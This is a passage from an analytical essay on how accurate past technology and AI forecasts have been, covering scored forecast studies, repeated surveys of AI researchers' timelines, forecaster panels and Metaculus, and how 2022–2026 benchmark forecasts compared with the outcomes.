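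A few famous surprises cannot supply the missing figure, but they suggest that it depends on how close the technology is and who makes the forecast. Two years before the Wrights flew, even they thought flight was far off. A year later they had changed their minds, though almost everyone else still thought so. Builders can also be too optimistic. Fusion researchers and Simon were confident that they were close, and were wrong by decades.

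AI forecasters therefore have to decide which mistake is the greater danger. If progress comes mainly from adding computing power and refining known methods, they risk repeating the solar forecasters' mistake of expecting a measured trend to stop. If human-level AI still needs an idea that nobody has had, researchers are closer to Szilard's position in 1938, and they can't judge from their graphs or their own discouragement whether someone is about to find it.

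## Large sets of technology forecasts scored afterwards

Famous misses such as solar power and driverless cars cannot show whether forecasters usually expect technologies too early or too late, and neither can famous successes. In 2014 the press praised the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about life fifty years later, but Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, called those verdicts anecdotal and knew of no systematic count.

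To find a success rate, a researcher has to check every forecast on a list written before the outcomes were clear, including the dull ones. Several researchers have done this and found success rates from 14 to 76 percent. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as a success. Some asked whether the predicted thing had happened by a deadline, others whether it had happened close to the predicted date. A technology predicted for 2020 that arrived in 2005 would pass only the first test, and one that arrived in 2023 would pass only the second.

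### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each prediction independently. Ratings of 1 ("Bingo") and 2 ("Okay") meant that it had come true, and the other ratings were 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"). A prediction passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred did. Predictions that were merely late usually failed, because "Not Yet" scored 3, so the 45 percent measures how many innovations arrived within 33 years rather than how many will ever arrive.

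Kahn and Wiener had expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, since they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But Kahn and Wiener call the 25 "less likely" innovations on their next list even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to chances of 17 to 83 percent, so they must have given the first hundred more than 83 percent. If so, they expected about twice as many innovations as arrived.

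About 80 percent of their forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than 50 percent in every other field. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Albright attributes the better record in computing to a trend that forecasters could already follow in 1967, when computing power was rising steadily and its cost was falling.

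The economist John Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Albright's scale could not capture an underestimate like that, because it counts a prediction that computers would spread as a success even if they spread faster and further than the forecaster imagined.

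### On time, or at all

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested dates more directly. The project began as work for the US Department of Defense and covered 310 forecasts that analysts could verify, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and fail if it came earlier or later.

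By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. Forecasts based on numerical data had the most accurate timing, while expert forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point. Fye and colleagues therefore concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

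One of the researchers, Carie Mullins, later ran a larger test of long forecasts for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) used 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, with forecasts of population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Analysts found 761 forecasts of ten years or more that were specific enough to check, and could establish the outcomes of 435. Mullins's tables show how many of these happened at all and how many happened on time.

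| Outcome by 2018 | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened within the allowed window | 152 | 35% |
| Happened too early or too late | 96 | 22% |
| No recorded occurrence | 187 | 43% |

Overall, 57 percent of the events happened, but more than a third of those happened outside the forecast window. The last row may include some events that happened at another time, because the analysts did not look for another date when a forecast said that something would still be true in 2000 and it wasn't. The 128 technology forecasts did slightly better than average, with 37 percent on time, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18 percent.

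Mullins found no sign that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. The success rate was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 33 percent for those of 11 to 20 years and 36 percent for longer ones. This conflicts with the steep drop in accuracy that Fye and colleagues reported, but they had discarded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, and the two samples cover different subjects. Neither study is a good basis for a general rule about how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead.

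### The most expert forecasters

Mullins's data also conflict with the idea that experts know what will happen, if not when. Only 22 of 61 expert forecasts had come true at all, compared with 54 of 80 based on numerical trends. But almost all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 poll by RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, and about half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population. Populations change slowly and are well recorded, so part of the gap between the methods is probably due to what they were used to forecast.

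RAND's poll used the Delphi method, in which organisers question a panel of experts anonymously, show them the group's answers and then ask again. Governments have since used the method for national technology surveys. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy examined the German survey of 1993 and the Austrian survey of 1998, both of which let participants rate their own expertise on each topic. Participants who rated themselves top experts tended to be too optimistic. According to Tichy, this was because they were personally involved in the field and underestimated how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it.

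Tichy's comparison is more useful than a list of overconfident experts because it covers people who answered the same questions. But Tichy was writing only a few years after the Austrian survey, when most of the long-range answers could not yet be proved right or wrong. The comparison can show that specialists expect more than people slightly further from the subject, but not which group was closer to the truth. Tichy's two explanations are reasons to think the less specialised group was.

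### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army project, a book by a defence analyst and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). After Kott and Perconti settled disagreements, the average score was 0.76.

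A technology scored 1 if any developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often do not buy a weapon until a war requires it. The standard is reasonable for judging what engineers can build, but it is far easier to meet than the 30 percent rule. If a 1996 forecast predicted a weapon for 2020 and the weapon appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, but Fye and colleagues would record a failure because their window would not have opened until about 2013.

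| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Came true by 2000, in the judges' view | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Happened within 30% of the forecast distance | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Technology existed by the deadline, with partial credit | 76% |

Some of Kott and Perconti's choices may have lowered the score. When an author wrote that a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti treated this as a flat prediction that it would exist, whereas Mullins excluded statements with words like "may" and "could". Kott and Perconti also published in 2018, two years before the deadline, so a technology that appeared in those two years would have counted against the forecasters.

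They also calculated that 72 of the 81 statements, or 89 percent, had pointed to a promising direction for research. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, offer their results as a reason for NATO to use long-range forecasts in managing research. That is defensible, since a research manager can benefit from knowing where to look even if the date is wrong. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly treats accuracy as desirable but not essential to a successful forecast. However, the 89 percent figure does not help someone who needs to know when a technology will arrive.

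### Better than guessing?

Naming the right few years for an event decades away is difficult, so Mullins compared the 35 percent success rate with that of random guesses. Each guess placed the event between 1 and 36 years ahead, and the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. Under the 30 percent rule, such guesses succeed 21 percent of the time. Forecasts from trends, computer models and scenarios all did clearly better.

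The expert forecasts did not beat guessing. With extreme errors removed, they succeeded 17 percent of the time. Mullins nonetheless concluded that all methods beat guessing, because the statistical test had not shown any of them to be worse. This reasoning is mistaken, because failing to prove that experts did worse than chance is not evidence that they did better. In an appendix that includes the extreme errors, the experts did significantly worse than chance on the same test.

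The 21 percent baseline is also too low for the longest forecasts. The allowed window grows with the forecast distance, so a thirty-year forecast can be nine years out in either direction and still succeed. According to Mullins's table, a random guess at that distance would be right 32 percent of the time. Real forecasts of more than twenty years were right 37 percent of the time, which is not much better. In another respect the baseline is too high, because it is calculated as if every predicted event eventually happens, and many had not happened.

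The earlier defence studies also had mixed results. Fye and colleagues found evidence that long-range forecasts did worse than a random guess. But New Space Economy reports that when the project grew to 1,055 verified forecasts, six of eight methods did significantly better than random guessing.

A cleaner comparison comes from a small study that Kott and Perconti cite. In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care, and a panel predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. The panel was right about 13. Guessing by coin toss would do that well only about one time in twenty. But the researchers did not put the same questions to ordinary well-informed people, who might have done as well as the panel.

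Defenders of long-range forecasting can therefore say that many forecasts contained real information, especially when they followed measured trends. The readings listed in EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* include Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. These comparisons can't support a verdict much stronger than "fine".

### Muehlhauser's case against the scoring

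Some critics doubt that the comparisons support even that. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the main studies to find out how far a funder should trust long-range forecasts, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from those studies.

One reason is vagueness. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder. Muehlhauser asks whether it would be enough for a machine to do well on IQ tests and nothing else, or to beat people at chess. If chess is enough, Deep Blue made the forecast true in 1997, but if "high-IQ" means able to think about anything, the forecast failed. Albright's judges had the same trouble, and disagreed most about predictions such as "new techniques for keeping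 physically fit".

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but far too confident if they gave each 90 percent. It is also usually impossible to tell how hard the predictions were, and a forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only what everyone already expects. Muehlhauser would like to compare forecasts with a simple alternative from the same time, such as a poll of educated people or a straight extension of the trend, but such comparisons seldom exist. He doesn't find the random guessers a convincing substitute.

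The forecasters may not have been trying very hard, either. Most had no reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never checked them.

Open Philanthropy knew in advance that Mullins's study would share several of these problems, because Mullins had modelled it on the one by Fye and colleagues. The finished study had others too. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the version of the essay with full notes, Muehlhauser objects that the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will *first* happen. This rule produces some odd results in the appendix. A 1967 forecast about the labour force in 2000 counts as wrong by 32 years because the analysts found that the condition it described first occurred in 1968, even though that condition could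 still have held in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

He considers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments better designed. Tetlock asked experts questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. But the questions were mostly political and economic, and in the results published in 2005, "long-term" usually meant three to five years.

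Muehlhauser's objections are strong against any particular percentage, but weaker against the finding that computing forecasts are more accurate, which recurs under different rules and judges. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data could not explain why. Kott and Perconti's military forecasts averaged 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Loose wording could explain part of the difference, since a forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" is easier to satisfy than one of human hibernation. But it would be surprising if wording explained all of it, because the difference also appears among military systems that the same scientists scored by the same standard.

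### How far forecasters are too optimistic

In the scored collections, the technologies that arrived were not generally later than forecast, although people who use past forecasts to discount new ones usually assume that technologies arrive late. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins found the same for longer forecasts. The events forecast by RAND's experts that did happen came six years earlier than predicted on average. Vague wording may explain some of that gap. The experts forecast a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers for 1984, and the analysts matched it to the bazooka of 1942. The analysts excluded that case as an outlier, but less extreme mismatches could remain.

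The averages also leave out predicted events that have not happened. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten inventions for 2000. By 2018, three have arrived five years early, three have arrived five years late, and four have not arrived. The average error for the six arrivals is zero, yet seven of the ten predictions were too optimistic. Mullins's data are roughly like this, with no recorded occurrence for more than two-fifths of the forecasts. However, a failed forecast about population or economic growth was not necessarily optimistic.

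Forecasters have therefore been too optimistic mainly about how many of the listed developments would happen in time. It is better to correct for this by allowing a larger chance that a technology will not come within the period than by adding a fixed number of years to every date. A fixed delay would make the good forecasts worse and still leave the date for human hibernation too early. The evidence supports a smaller correction for computing, where about four-fifths of Kahn and Wiener's predictions came true.

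Even this covers only the technologies that somebody thought to predict. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count inventions that appeared by 2020 but were on nobody's list, and they say that such studies generally leave these out. Forecasters expected too little in each of those cases, so a list of predictions will always make them look more optimistic than they were.

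## Surveys that ask AI researchers the same question again

Surveys avoid much of the bias in published predictions. The organisers pick a group, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and ask all of them the same question, including those who expect human-level AI in a hundred years. If they repeat the question in the same words a few years later, they can directly measure how far the expected date has moved. In the best series, the date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then jumped thirteen years closer. An older poll suggests that it had been moving later for decades before that.

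### A poll from 1972

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. The poll asked how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Coefficient Giving, 27 percent of those who answered said 20 years or less, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50.

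Most of the field evidently did not share Simon and Minsky's optimism. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's poll was fifty years, longer than in almost every later survey she knew of. Most of those gave thirty to forty. The poll also covers far more people than all the other known predictions of its time combined, but the collection that Armstrong and Sotala analysed gave it the same weight as a single optimist's prediction.

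The poll came 16 years after the field's founding conference, so it cannot show what researchers believed in 1960. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said almost nothing about the method and may not have run the poll himself. The answer options were also far apart, and Grace suspects that some people who would have said 35 years had to choose 50. If the middle group's real expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median expected wait was about 42 years, which gives a date of 2014 instead of 2022.

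### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) began the modern series. It reports a 2016 survey sent to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, of whom 352 (21 percent) replied. In 2022 Grace's team surveyed authors from the same two conferences, and about 740 (17 percent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered six conferences and journals and drew 2,778 replies (15 percent).

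The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A smaller group instead estimated when it would be possible to build machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years in which the average reached 10 and 50 percent. The 50 percent date is therefore not the middle respondent's answer.

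| Question | Chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every task | 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every job | 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Every job | 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

The date in the first row moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, a slip of about −0.2, and then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, a slip of about −11. If the expected wait for human-level AI had stayed the same, the date would have moved later, to 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. Over the whole period the slip was about −2, so the expected wait shrank by roughly three years for every year that passed.

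The other rows are less consistent. The 50 percent date for jobs moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, a slip of more than 4 years per year, then moved 48 years earlier in 2023. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the swing may be noise. Both 10 percent dates were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, even though the 50 percent dates were much earlier.

The longer record, starting from the 1972 poll, looks worse. The median forecast in that poll was between 2014 and 2022, depending on how one reads the middle group, and the 2016 median was 2061. The forecast therefore moved back 39 to 47 years in 44 years, a slip of about one year per year. This fits the "always twenty years away" joke well, except that the wait stayed at forty-odd years. An unknown part of the slip comes from the wording, because the 2016 test, doing every task better and more cheaply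 than people, is harder than the 1972 test of showing adult human intelligence.

The obvious explanation for the jump in 2023 is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which preceded it. The wider pool of respondents probably did not cause it, because those who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Only 45 of the people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, however, and in a field growing this fast, the results can shift because the membership changes, even if no individual researcher changes their mind. That is a serious possibility for the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but much less likely for the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

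### Tasks or jobs, years or probabilities

A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job, yet in 2023 respondents' date for jobs was 69 years later than their date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before the question about all jobs, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last replaced. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

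A subtler change in wording also affects the answers. The organisers asked half the respondents for the years by which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the chance by each. Someone with a settled opinion would give equivalent answers to both versions. In 2023, answers to the first version implied an even chance within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

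The second version also makes the very late dates less reliable. Its furthest year is usually fifty years ahead, which in 2023 meant 2073. For respondents who were given this version, a date such as 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers chose to fit.

Saying only that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 is misleading, because the date depends on how the question is worded. The change between surveys is more reliable than the date, since a wording that adds the same number of years to every survey's answer doesn't affect the difference between them. The later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was also shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37, so the wording cannot account for the shift. But the effect of wording does vary between surveys. The gap between the answers for jobs and tasks was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

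### Who answers

About four in five of the researchers who received these surveys did not reply, and those who did may have had unusual views. The organisers tried to limit this bias by offering payment and keeping the invitations vague. In 2016, Grace and colleagues also looked up a random sample of 399 people who had not replied and found that they differed only slightly from those who had in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This rules out some kinds of bias, but the two groups could still have had different views about AI, since people with the same career can disagree completely.

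Where the organisers could measure a bias in who replied, it made the overall forecast later. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports that people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply in 2023, and that they expected AI sooner. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected AI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. A change in the share of respondents from each region could therefore move the overall date even if nobody changed their mind.

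Choosing a different group can change the answer even more. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. Epoch AI characterises them as roughly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Optimists are also more likely to become AI researchers, so surveys of researchers would be biased even if everyone responded. This bias would affect the slip only if it had grown stronger or weaker between surveys.

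### Were the 2016 respondents good forecasters?

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The essayist Scott Alexander checked the predictions in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and at first judged them "just right". By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than expected and six later. Respondents had expected AI to write a good history essay in 2023, and he recorded it as doing so that year. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds. They had been 90 percent sure that AI would beat the best players by 2023, but it had not.

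The balance is less even without two milestones that Alexander's first table lists as reached but his later tables list as unreached. One is in transcribing speech and the other in building a 3D model from video. Of the remaining milestones that were reached or overdue, four came early and eight were late or overdue, though three of the eight were late by a year or less. This suggests mild over-optimism, but most of the other milestones were not yet due. For at least one of those, the respondents gave far too late a date. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and AI systems are already proving new theorems of that standard.

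Alexander withdrew his verdict after looking at the 2022 survey, which had asked about the same milestones. AI had reached nine of them by the time he wrote, all earlier than its respondents expected. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents predicted that milestone for 2027. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

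The earliest date the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late in 2023. Alexander also stresses that none came later than expected, but for this reason that isn't evidence of anything. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached are much better evidence, because the respondents made their forecasts without knowing the outcome and expected those milestones years too late.

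He suspects that people who have never thought about a milestone pick a wait that sounds reasonable, and pick about the same wait whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, or half a year for each year that passed. His tables support his suspicion more strongly than he mentions. In 2016, 15 of the 32 milestones had a median date of exactly 2026, ten years away. In 2022, 16 of them had a median date of exactly 2027, five years away. Those 16 shared the same round number despite being as different as folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, winning at poker and working out the physics of a virtual world.

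The good result for 2016 is therefore weak evidence of skill. If people say "ten years" for half of the milestones, some of their answers will come true on time whenever progress is fast enough. The 2022 respondents also did poorly at predicting the order of the milestones, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. But a habit of giving round numbers cannot explain the whole series, because respondents did revise their forecasts, though only after they had seen progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier, as did the date by which AI was expected to be able to do every task.

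### Surveys and panels since 2023

Grace's team ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has begun regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

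Under the panel's definition, AGI is a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

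The experts' date of 2050 for a 50 percent chance of AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80 percent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent. Their date for a 75 percent chance, on the same assumption, was 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 60 percent. The overall chance would thus reach 50 percent around 2057, though this figure is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

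That date is ten years later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though the target is easier and there had been nearly three more years of progress. The panel includes many people who are not AI researchers, and the question depends on when a majority of them will agree, so the difference does not show that forecasts have moved later. It does show that many experts do not share the short timelines of some AI companies.

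The panel can measure changes of mind better than the surveys because it asks the same people again. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved slightly, in the same direction as the 2023 survey. They had reason to move, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests.

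### Forecasters who revise in public

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can post a prediction and change it later. The site combines the predictions, giving more weight to people with better records. Its two most popular AI questions ask about general AI, but both set a lower bar than "every task", so a Metaculus date for "AGI" is not comparable with the dates in the surveys. The easier question requires a system to pass the SAT (a US college admission test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system to give expert answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also include a Turing test.

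The site's record on AI is respectable but not outstanding. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on AI. The advantage on AI was thus about 70 percent as large as the overall one, though Alexander calls it about half as large. The analysis could include only questions whose answers were already known, so it is little help in judging forecasts of AGI decades ahead.

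Individual forecasters who explain their revisions are easier to learn from, because a reader can see what changed their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that they then moved their dates later, and afterward earlier again. Both forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

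Much of the change came from Kokotajlo's revised estimate of how fast AI is improving at software tasks. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months and now thought it was doubling every four. He had also expected that AI would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much.

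That second change was a judgement about how good AI has to be. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, going from one-year tasks to three-year tasks takes a little over six months. Lowering the requirement would therefore account for about a third of the year and a half his date moved, and a critic could reject that third while accepting all of METR's measurements of how fast AI is improving.

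Revising dates both earlier and later is a good sign in a forecaster. If Kokotajlo's dates had always moved later, his readers could have predicted the next delay and added it themselves, as people who tell the "always twenty years away" joke do. But revising in both directions doesn't show that mid-2028 is right. He and Lifland used the same model and much of the same data, and their medians were still two years apart.

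## Short-range AI forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI for 2028 or 2050, but forecasts of next year's AI test scores and revenues come due quickly. Since 2022, several groups have recorded such forecasts as answers to fixed questions. Most forecasters underestimated AI, the opposite of the mistake in the twenty-year joke, though the heads of AI companies more often overestimated it.

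### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, then debated in teams and revised their answers. They were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

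*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report by the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the chances that participants had assigned to four things AI went on to do.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
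|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results were closely related, because much the same improvement in language models led to all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500.

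Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The superforecasters did worse on AI but seem to have made up for it on other questions, such as those on climate technology. Both groups overestimated its progress, but the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

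So the same people, in the same tournament, expected too much of hydrogen and too little of AI. Moving all their technology forecasts later would have made the hydrogen forecasts more accurate and the AI forecasts less accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

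Forecasters had underestimated AI in earlier contests too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. AI's results on tests such as MATH fell at the extreme upper end of what experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money also underestimated test scores, but expected too much growth in computing power and the number of AI publications, and to a lesser extent in economic measures.

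### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in an online survey about a year earlier. This group did much better, but they were the mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines, who were hardly typical of forecasters. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3, which appeared in December 2024.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
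|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench. For Cybench, forecasters expected a rise of 27 points, but the actual rise was 47. Some did not extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a rise of about 16 points when the actual rise was 9.

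Respondents did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

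They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd's verdict in October 2026 was much harsher. By his scoring, superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Several of his figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which collects precise forecasts from 339 experts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts.

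| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
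| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |

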